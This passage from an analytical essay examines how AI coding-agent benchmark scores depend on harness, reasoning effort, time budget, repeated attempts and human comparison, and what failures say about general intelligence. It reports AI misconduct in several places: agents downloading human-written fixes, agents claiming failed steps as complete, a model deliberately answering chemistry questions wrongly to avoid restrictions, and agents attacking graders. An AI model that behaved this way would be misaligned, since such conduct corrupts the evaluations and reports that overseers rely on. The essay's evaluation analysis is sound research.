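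A smaller study of agents taking over existing projects supports the same conclusion. In *Take It From Here* (2026), six combinations of model and harness had to work out the current requirements from a long history of earlier conversations. They fully delivered 4.95% of the requested changes on average. When they were given the correct requirements, the figure rose to only 8.11%. Their code nearly always built and usually preserved old behaviour, but it rarely implemented the requested changes correctly.

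The need to coordinate with colleagues doesn't by itself make a task too hard for the best models. *ORGWorld* (2026) tested agents on simulated days of office work with 15 colleagues and a project that depended on them. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays without an error or a prohibited action, although 13 of the 18 models completed under 20%. The work consisted of general business duties rather than large code changes, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those on SWE-CoWork, but they suggest that SWE-CoWork is hard largely because of the engineering.

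SWE-CoWork uses one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to play all the colleagues, and does not test whether real colleagues would answer differently. A person might volunteer a fact that the agent forgot to ask about, or might ignore its messages for a week. The detailed analysis covers only Opus 5.5 and relies on GPT-6 Astra to classify that model's behaviour.

### Experts and novices

Users of different skill get different results from the same agent. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users they rated as experts had verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for those they rated as novices.

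Expertise and success are both inferred from session records, not measured in a controlled test. Precise instructions and well-aimed corrections suggest an expert, while passing tests or a commit suggest that the work succeeded. A session can go well without leaving such evidence, so the figures do not mean that experts fail two-thirds of the time.

Counting only verified successes could by itself produce the gap between experts and novices. Suppose the agent succeeds in half of all sessions, whoever is using it. If experts check the result in 60% of their sessions and novices in 30%, experts will have verified success in 30% of sessions and novices in 15%. Experts would appear twice as successful even though their code was no better.

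Experts and novices probably also give agents different tasks. An engineer may ask for a small change to a program she knows well, while a beginner asks for an entire application. A session that goes well may make a user look more expert than she is, because someone whose agent keeps failing has fewer chances to give confident, precise instructions.

Even so, some of the link between users' expertise and agents' success is probably causal. In RealSWE, stating the desired behaviour raised the solve rate on bug reports by eight points, and experts are better able to state it. They are also more likely to notice a fault and explain it. To measure the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same tasks and agent, and have the same grader judge all the results.

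### The conversation behind the billing migration

Suppose the developer did mention the old address, but in the third message of a long conversation. By the twelfth message, the agent had reworked the service twice and the address no longer worked. The request wasn't underspecified, since the agent had the information. The agent either forgot the requirement or broke it during a later revision.

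She can collect everything she said into one request and run it several times in fresh sessions, starting from the original code. If these runs succeed, the model can do the migration, and the failure probably arose in the conversation. She could then keep the requirements in a list and have the agent retest every item after each revision.

If another team owns the program that uses the old address, she should also read the agent's messages to that team. The agent may never have asked, or it may have asked, been told "I'll check tomorrow" and carried on without following up. A fuller request from her would fix the immediate problem in either case, but only if she knew what the other team knew.

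## Tools, budget and repeated attempts

An agent with a complete request and helpful colleagues can still fail because its harness drops something important, it runs out of time, or it happens to go wrong on that run. Elicitation largely consists of improving these conditions. It matters because failing the billing migration shows only that the model didn't complete it under those conditions, while completing it once shows that the model can do it, provided it didn't copy the answer or fool the grader.

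### When repeated failure shows a limit

Repeating an attempt rules out bad luck, but slowly. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls below 5% only when p is greater than

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When every attempt at a task fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 53% after 4 attempts, 26% after 10 and 8% after 36. Zeng and colleagues ran each model four times on every Multi-step SWE task, so a model that failed a task every time might still succeed on it about half the time. The 38 tasks that no model solved are better evidence of difficulty, because the nine models failed each of them a total of 36 times.

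Repeated failure is good evidence of a limit in the model when a reference solution passes the grader, an independent engineer has judged that the request includes all the necessary information, and the evaluator has tried other harnesses, effort settings and budgets until further changes stopped helping. The evidence is stronger if the failures share a cause that predicts results on new tasks. For example, a model might fail whenever two running programs have to share data but pass otherwise similar tasks where they don't.

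### The same model in different harnesses

Claude Opus 4.6's scores in nine harnesses on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard differed by up to 22 points, but nobody had checked how much scores vary between runs of the same harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation by repeating many of their runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool.

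On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same agent changed the result of a median of 13% of tasks between pairs of runs. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

Some pairings did make a difference. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the easier tasks, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. But with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

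Other comparisons give conflicting results on how much a developer's own harness helps its models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage over METR's default harnesses for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) also found no significant advantage on 80 private tasks, though its results don't rule out a difference of several points. But CAIS measured large gaps for OpenAI's smaller models on SWE-Bench Pro, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) also measured large gaps in *LoopsBench*, a benchmark of 112 long projects.

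| Model and tasks | General harness | Developer's own harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hard Verified tasks | 82% | 81% | Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 80 private tasks | 50.0% | 48.8% | Arjmandi |
| GPT-5.5, 80 private tasks | 54.4% | 55.6% | Arjmandi |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4 mini, SWE-Bench Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4% | 52.1% | CAIS |
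| GPT-5.4, LoopsBench | 7.1% | 18.8% | Li and colleagues |

A strong model on a short task may need little from its harness, with weaker models and longer tasks depending on it more. When the record of a long task outgrows the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, the harness selects what to keep. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to a window of about 20,000 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool output and reacted when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Most users have much larger windows, but a long enough task will fill those too.

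Harnesses can differ far more in cost and token use than in score. Liu and Han found that, with one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task, while scores for the same model differed by at most 8 points. An agent with a fixed token budget could therefore run out in one harness and finish comfortably in another.

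### Reasoning effort

Many current models have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem in writing before it acts. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) varied it on game-development tasks, and *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) did so on hard tasks in existing codebases:

| Model and tasks | Solved at low effort | At high effort | At the highest setting tested |
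|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 47 game tasks | 7 | 19 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 25 codebase tasks | 12 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5, 25 codebase tasks | 17 | 18 | 16 |

Two of the three models scored much higher at high effort than at low effort, but none improved further at the highest setting. The small drops at that setting could be chance, but more reasoning also takes more time. In the codebase tests, all six runs that timed out and all four that produced an empty patch were at high effort or above. Raising the effort without raising the time limit may therefore lower the score.

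The measured benefit of more reasoning effort can depend on the metric. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), raising Opus 4.7 from high effort to the next setting barely changed its average score, from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42, but increased the runs with full marks on the first try from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18.

When a model scores the same at every effort level, the tasks may have been too easy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports identical scores for Opus 5 at five effort levels on two tasks. On one task, the model passed 29 of 31 checks, which seemed to leave room for improvement, but the two failures turned out to be faults in the study's own grader.

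*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared eight models on four benchmarks and found that models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. Some of those failures are probably due to chance, since rerunning a model at the same effort also changes many results. For every model and benchmark, starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a failure did at least as well as always using the highest. However, this strategy allows several attempts at a task and requires a reliable way to detect failed attempts.

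### Time and tokens

Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed at that point. Of the 81 runs that hit the limit, 22 already contained a passing patch. Artificial Analysis would give those 22 runs zero. Grading the code is better for testing whether the model could write a passing patch, while giving a zero is better for testing whether the agent can finish a job on its own. It is unclear how many of the other 59 runs would have passed with more time.

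Extra time helps only if the agent uses it well. In Multi-step SWE, most failing agents stopped early, and a model's passing and failing attempts at the same step lasted about equally long. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) offers a possible reason: agents often recover from small mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, but rarely abandon a wrong idea about what caused the bug. An agent with the wrong idea could work for another three hours without getting closer to a fix.

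*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on 15 hard coding tasks, comparing separate attempts with repeated revision of one attempt at equal token budgets. With 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80% of tasks and revision solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78% and revision solved 93%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a larger budget helps more when the agent gets feedback on its mistakes.

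### Network access

In early runs, Liu and Han gave agents access to the web. Agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the human-written fix in 312 of 439 attempts, compared with 4 of 445 for agents using Claude models. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked access to everything except the model and a store of software packages.

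Blocking network access can make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The OpenCode harness downloads its search program the first time an agent uses it, so its search tools did not work offline until Liu and Han installed the program in advance.

Artificial Analysis gives agents internet access on Terminal-Bench and uses a model to review every attempt that passes. Agents may install packages and read documentation, and searching without finding the solution carries no penalty, but an attempt that retrieves the solution scores zero. The score therefore depends on how reliably the reviewing model detects these attempts.

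### Sending the agent back to work

Agents often stop before the job is done, so developers have built *continuation loops*, programs that restart an agent on the remaining work. LoopsBench tests how much these loops help. Its tasks come from sequences of pull requests, university programming projects and series of research papers, each of which originally spanned at least two and a half months. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into more than 5,300 separately tested units and mapped the dependencies between them. A unit's tests apply once everything it depends on passes, and they continue to apply afterwards. An agent solves a task only if every test passes at the end.

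The best agent, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, solved 19 tasks (17%) without continuation and 28 (25%) with it. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 14% to 21%. A restart gives the agent another chance to work and an updated account of what is left, so either could explain the gain. Even with continuation, the best agent left three-quarters of the tasks unsolved, so stopping early was only part of the problem. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 would probably do better.

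Li and colleagues also compared four kinds of loop. One that split the work among several agents solved 24.1% of its tasks, and one that started a new session each time solved 7.8%. No whole number of tasks out of 112 equals 7.8%, so the loops apparently ran on different sets of tasks, and the comparison is weak evidence that one design is better.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of Multi-step SWE tasks per attempt. If every task gave it the same 18.5% chance and attempts were independent, it would solve

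1 − (1 − 0.185)⁴ = 56%

of tasks at least once in four attempts. It actually solved 31.9%. The same calculation overestimates the other agents too:

| Agent and benchmark | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if all tasks were equally hard | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Multi-step SWE | 18.5% | 4 | 56% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Multi-step SWE | 17.8% | 4 | 54% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Multi-step SWE | 10.1% | 4 | 35% | 27.5% |
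| Claude Opus 4.7, LoopsBench | 25.0% | 3 | 58% | 26.8% |

The predictions fail because the agent solves some tasks more reliably than others. Extra attempts help only with tasks that it solves some of the time. If Opus 5.5 always solved 18.5% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its score after four attempts would still be 18.5%.

The language model's results fit a simple pattern in which it has a 56% chance of solving each of a third of the tasks and no chance on the rest. It would then never solve more than that third, however many attempts it had, and four attempts would be enough to solve most of them. But four attempts are too few to distinguish a task it can't solve from one it has a 1% chance of solving, and with a 1% chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time. The gap between 56% and 31.9% therefore shows that some tasks are consistently much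 harder for the model than others, but not that the hard ones are impossible.

Agents also differ in consistency. Fable 5.1 solves far more tasks than Gemini 4 Argon on a single attempt, but Argon solves slightly more within four attempts (19 tasks to Fable's 17). The two-task difference could be chance, but Argon clearly gains more from repeated attempts.

Even with feedback between attempts, extra attempts help less than they would if all tasks were equally hard. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a model trained to learn from failed attempts solved 41.7% of tasks on the first attempt, 52.8% within two and 70.7% within eleven. If all tasks had been equally hard, two independent attempts would have solved 66%.

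### Finding the good attempt

A user has no hidden tests for checking which attempt worked. *Before the Rollout Ends* tested programs that choose among eight attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The best program closed about half the gap between choosing at random and always choosing a correct attempt when there was one. If a program did as well with Opus 5.5's four attempts on Multi-step SWE, the user would get a complete solution on about 25% of tasks, compared with 18.5% from choosing at random and 31.9% from always choosing a correct attempt when there was one.

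Pass@4 is still the right measure of capability, because a successful attempt shows what the model can do even if the user can't tell which of the four succeeded. It also matters to users who have a good way to check the attempts. For example, an engineer who wants a function to run twice as fast can time all four versions and test that their output is unchanged.

### Which harness and which score to report

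A common harness may suit some models better than others, though testing every model in the same one, as CAIS does, seems the fairest way to compare them. In the CAIS harness, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 56.7% to 50.5%. In the scores their developers reported, GPT-5.4 led 57.7% to 53.4%.

When a model runs in its developer's own harness, a better score may come from better software around the model. Multi-step SWE used developers' own harnesses for only some models. The Claude, GPT and Grok models ran in their developers' harnesses, the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiMo models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 4 Argon ran in mini-SWE-agent at a lower effort setting than most of the others. The benchmark therefore ranks combinations of model, harness and effort setting.

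A model's score can depend on which company runs it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the choice of provider among the reasons that scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare. Arjmandi restricted requests for DeepSeek's model to one provider because others might serve a version that stores its numbers less precisely.

The best setup depends on what the score is for. To estimate capability, an evaluator should try several harnesses with a generous budget, report the best result, and then rerun the winning combination, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. Someone choosing a product needs the score from a single attempt at default settings, plus the cost and time per task. If only the capability estimate is published, the product will look better than most customers will find it. A default-settings score on its own can understate what the model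 is capable of.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

In experiments, models have sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently, or done badly on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described a model that deliberately answered chemistry questions wrongly after reading that a high score could prevent its release. According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

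Deliberate failure of this kind probably has little effect on ordinary coding scores. Unlike the chemistry test, a coding benchmark normally gives the model no reason to fail, and developers train models heavily to pass tests. Most of the misconduct that researchers have found on coding benchmarks, such as copying the human fix or attacking the grader, also raises scores. A model that recognises a benchmark may therefore be more likely to score too high than too low.

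An agent may stop with an hour left for simpler reasons than deliberate failure, such as trusting its own inadequate tests. Deliberate failure would be more plausible if a model failed easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or if its score jumped after brief training on a few correct solutions.

Evaluators can count open refusals. Artificial Analysis reports how often safety refusals end an attempt, and a 2% rate can lower an agent's score by at most two points. Some agents respond to a refusal by switching to another, often weaker, model to finish the task, so their scores partly reflect that model's performance.

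The possibility that a model is failing deliberately deserves more weight when a high score would lead to restrictions, as in tests for dangerous abilities. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it examined the model's written reasoning as well as its scores, and considered OpenAI's statements about how the company had trained the model and tried to bring out its abilities.

### Better conditions for the billing migration

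The developer should first check how the failed run ended. If the run hit a time limit or a response broke off halfway, she knows what to fix. If the agent never ran the invoicing code, she can give it a test database.

If she finds nothing obvious, she can combine high effort, a longer time limit, a different harness and a continuation loop, and run the migration several times from the original code. If a run succeeds, she can remove these changes one at a time to see which were necessary. If she tries ten runs and all fail, the model's success rate even under these conditions is probably below 26%, and she would do better to divide the migration into smaller jobs than to keep retrying.

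## What failures show about general intelligence

If the agent failed the billing migration ten times in a row, some people would conclude that its model isn't really intelligent, or is clever only in a narrow way. Others would conclude the opposite from the same model's benchmark scores. Both groups would be using a sample of tasks to judge general intelligence, a term with at least three common meanings.

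### Breadth, learning and paid work

One meaning is breadth of competence. In *Universal Intelligence*, published in 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(e)

The sum runs over every environment e that a computer could simulate. V(e) is the reward the agent can expect there, and K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so failing to migrate a billing service with thousands of files would lower the total by an amount too small to measure. Most people who talk about breadth want complicated real work to count for more. But even on a looser version of the measure, one failure rules out only one of a very large number of tasks.

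François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Suppose two agents fail the same migration. One has trained on thousands of migrations to the same framework, while the other is reading the framework's manual for the first time. The first agent's failure is a much worse sign about its intelligence. AI companies rarely publish what their models trained on, so outsiders usually can't tell which case they are looking at.

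Commercially, the most important meaning of general intelligence is the ability to do paid work. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A billing migration is economically valuable work, so failing at one counts directly against a system meeting this description. But a system could fail at many tasks and still outperform humans at most work, and we can't tell whether it outperforms them without knowing how people would have done.

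A model can have general intelligence in one of these senses but not in another. A model trained on every occupation at enormous expense might do most paid work and still be a slow learner by Chollet's standard, while a quick learner with little experience might not yet be able to do any job.

### The argument from failure

Written out in full, the argument from a failed coding task has four premises:

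1. A generally intelligent system would complete this task.
2. The agent did not complete it.
3. The cause of the failure lies in the model.
4. The missing ability is general, and not specific to this kind of task.

Therefore the model is not generally intelligent.

A failure shows that a system lacks general intelligence only if the failure was not caused by something outside the system's control or by a narrow gap in knowledge. Capable people also fail, often for reasons outside their control, and all three meanings of general intelligence allow for some narrow gaps.

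A recorded failure may come from a flaw in the grader rather than the agent. OpenAI estimates that around 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, so a single failed task on that benchmark is poor evidence about the agent. A large number of failures on well-tested tasks is better evidence.

Better conditions help, but most of the failures in RealSWE and SWE-CoWork persisted when the requests were more complete, which supports blaming the model. Concluding that the model lacks general intelligence also requires two assumptions that are harder to defend, namely that a generally intelligent system would have succeeded and that the missing ability is a general one.

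### A skilled engineer with the same ticket

Suppose the company gives the migration to a skilled engineer who has never seen the billing service, and she gets only the request the agent got. She can't speak to colleagues or watch real invoices go out, and she has to submit her work once, without a review. If another team's program depends on the old address and she has no access to that program, she will probably break it, as the agent did, and nobody would conclude from this that she lacks general intelligence.

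In his paper on performance and competence, Firestone recommends putting people under the machine's constraints before drawing conclusions from a comparison. He and Zhenglong Zhou had already done this with images that fool image-recognition systems, such as a pattern of yellow and black stripes that a system labels "school bus". They asked people to guess which label a machine would choose from a short list, and people usually picked the machine's answer. The label looks absurd partly because the system had to choose one of its labels and couldn't answer "stripes". A coding agent that has to submit a patch and can't ask anyone questions is in a similar position.

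People also fail under benchmark conditions. METR's task set includes tasks that none of the people it hired completed, as ErnestScribbler notes. Time limits can make the comparison worse. Agents had only a few hours for the first step of Multi-step SWE's PHP interpreter task, which has a 37,000-line reference solution. No engineer could type that much code in that time, let alone design it, so failing such a step doesn't show that an agent lacks general intelligence.

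The human success rate also determines how strongly a failure suggests that the agent is less able than a skilled engineer. Suppose an equally able agent would complete the migration as often as engineers do, while a less able one would have the 44% chance estimated earlier. If engineers succeed 90% of the time under the same conditions, an equally able agent would fail 10% of the time and a less able one 56%, so a failure cuts the odds of equal ability more than fivefold. If engineers succeed only half the time, the failure rates are 50% and 56%, and a failure barely changes the odds. Few coding benchmarks report how people do under the agents' conditions, so anyone making this argument usually has to guess the human success rate.

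The thought experiment doesn't excuse everything, however. An engineer who had never run the invoicing code would probably know that, and would mention it when she handed over the work. The agents on Multi-step SWE often reported failed steps as complete. A thin request and a lack of colleagues can't explain why an agent claims to have finished. (Engineers overclaim too, and it would be useful to know how often they do it in the same situation.)

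### Narrow gaps and general weaknesses

Some failures clearly have local causes, such as an agent not knowing a framework's latest release or misreading a screenshot. A weakness should count as general only if it appears in work on quite different subjects and persists with a different model and harness.

The developer can run a small version of this test. She could ask the agent to migrate the company's email service to the same framework, then give it an equally long job that involves no framework, such as reconciling two years of accounts. If the agent failed only the two migrations, that would suggest a gap in the model's knowledge of the framework. If it also submitted wrong accounts without checking them against the bank statements, she would have found a broader weakness.

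Agents may have a general weakness in judging whether their own work is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work where that judgment matters more than the programming. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and open access to the web to answer each question and write its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The answers aren't public, so they can't have leaked, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

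The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers outright, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The run records show where the research went wrong. The agents began with hypotheses close to those of the human authors but abandoned them after tests on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. Both agents finished with over half of the model budget unspent and with papers over the length limit.

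Much of this resembles the coding failures. Agents on Multi-step SWE also stopped with time left, and coding agents also rarely drop a mistaken idea about the cause of a bug. The harness probably doesn't explain this, because the same problems appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reports something similar in a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. In METR's June evaluation, the model solved software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

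The study is better evidence about how agents go wrong than about how far they are behind people. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. It also has no human comparison. The original authors took months, and a good researcher new to the question might well produce a rejected paper in six days.

### Tasks that call for judgment

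METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that METR considers relevant to automating AI research but that no program can score. According to Newsroom America, in one task models design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then score. Designing a good evaluation is hard because the designer has to anticipate unfair tests, missing requirements and ways of cheating, and may find out that the evaluation is bad only after many agents have attempted it.

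METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true only if the bar is somewhat lower than usefulness, or if they refer to different sets of attempts. In either case, the models are still weak at this task.

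In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The task is probably the one METR (2026) used in September to test Opus 5.5, which draws on the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, voting systems and the philosophy of mind. Experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism is good, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the point it attacks is, how successfully it attacks that point, and its overall value.

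One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" and that all of her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of the argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since reporting that someone holds a moral belief is a statement of fact. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 made the same mistake as the critique, rating its strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1.0.

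Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its ranking of critiques of the same text with the experts' ranking. For each pair the model puts in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between the two expert ratings. Reversing critiques that the experts rated 0 and 1 adds a penalty of 1, while reversing two rated 0.30 and 0.35 adds only 0.05.

A model's score on the dataset tended to follow its general capability, although letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help. This is some evidence against the view that philosophical judgment is a separate faculty that language models lack. But the scores measure agreement with particular raters. One of them, Cooper, judged 946 of the 951 critiques, and a model that disagrees with her is not always wrong. The scores may also overstate models' ability, because long critiques by the researchers themselves are almost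 always strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognising their style.

### From high scores to general ability

The reverse argument is that a model that solves most of SWE-bench Verified should be generally capable, because a person who could do so would be a capable engineer and could probably learn to do many other jobs.

The inference works for people because their abilities tend to go together and they haven't practised on millions of similar problems beforehand. Neither condition reliably holds for models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmarks favour well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily checked results, and much human work isn't like that. METR's Joel Becker argues, in a talk summarised by AI Engineer, that equalling an expert's score doesn't show that a model matches the expert in the setting a user cares about.

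Acceptance by human judges can also make a system seem more capable than it is. In 2025, one of three papers by the automated system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues warn that such papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

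The mathematics of 2026 is much better evidence, because no model could have memorised answers that nobody had yet found. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how in October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with AI. In December, Anthropic posted a short paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old open question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

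These results refute some of the stronger conclusions people draw from coding failures. A system that can settle such problems can evidently sustain a long chain of dependent reasoning and find ideas that experts had missed, so a broken billing service can't show that AI systems are incapable of either. The results are also some evidence of judgment, because searching for a proof requires deciding which approaches to pursue, often for a long time before there is any sign of success.

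But a mathematical problem comes with an exact statement of what would solve it, and other people had already decided that these problems were worth solving. A developer who asks for a better billing service hasn't defined success exactly or decided which problems are worth solving, and she may not know what she wants until she sees it. The mathematical results therefore show great ability where success is precisely defined, but they don't show how well the same systems choose their own questions or recognise that an answer isn't good enough.

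A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't be trusted to test an invoice would be unsurprising, though a human engineer like that would be very strange. Success or failure at one task is therefore weaker evidence about a model's general intelligence than about a person's.

### Thirteen months of the Remote Labor Index

Conclusions drawn from failures also go out of date quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives agents real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

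In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same table gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so even an estimate based on leading models from earlier that autumn would have been only about half the new score.

In October 2025, agents failed almost all freelance projects. If they failed because they lacked a basic ingredient of intelligence, later models must have gained it within 13 months. That may have happened, or many of the early failures may have had narrower causes, such as files that wouldn't open or parts of a project that the agent never delivered. Either way, the failures were weak evidence about what the next generation of models would be able to do.

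The index is most relevant to the definition of general intelligence as the ability to do paid work. By that standard, 41.3% falls far short of "most economically valuable work", especially as the index excludes physical labour and jobs that depend on conversation with a client. But the score is hard to interpret, because a second freelancer wouldn't score 100% either. A professional would match or beat an equally good one about half the time if ties were rare, but much more often if judges accepted any competent result as equal. In that second case, the gap between a professional and the best agent would be much wider.

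### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they object to forecasts that assume the same progress on all other tasks as on those that can be checked automatically.

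The gap may come from how models are trained. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a fast and reliable way to judge each attempt. A test suite can check code in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction works, and two experts may still disagree.

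Evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. Naam adds that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's models can complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than his extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His extrapolations are rough, as the earlier comparison with METR's figures showed, but a gap that widens over time is harder to explain by a single wrong conversion factor.

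Whether the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing depends partly on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose success on verifiable tasks rises from 60% to 95% while success on open-ended tasks rises from 5% to 25%. The difference grows from 55 to 70 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 12 to under 4. Most open-ended work also has no agreed success rate from which to calculate either measure. METR's Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

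The Remote Labor Index is a problem for a simple version of the view, because people rather than programs judge its projects, yet scores on it have risen as fast as on many coding benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that a freelance project comes with a brief, and that a client can see fairly quickly whether an animation or a floor plan is any good. That seems right, but it means verifiability is a matter of degree. We would then expect progress to come first on work that people can check quickly, and later on work that is slow to check and whose quality is contested.

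Those who expect the gap to close soon rely mainly on the speed of AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets a METR investigation of Anthropic as showing that AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress there. She writes that if that acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI is already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised, so full automation is closer.

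But a doubled pace doesn't by itself show that models' judgment is improving. If models do nearly all the engineering while researchers still choose the experiments and interpret the results, progress could easily double even if the models' judgment stayed the same. It would then slow again once human judgment became the main constraint. Davidson allows that a different constraint, a shortage of computing power for experiments, might start to matter later.

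METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, and its evaluation fits this more cautious reading. METR (2026) calls the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit that summary, though METR approved the final text.

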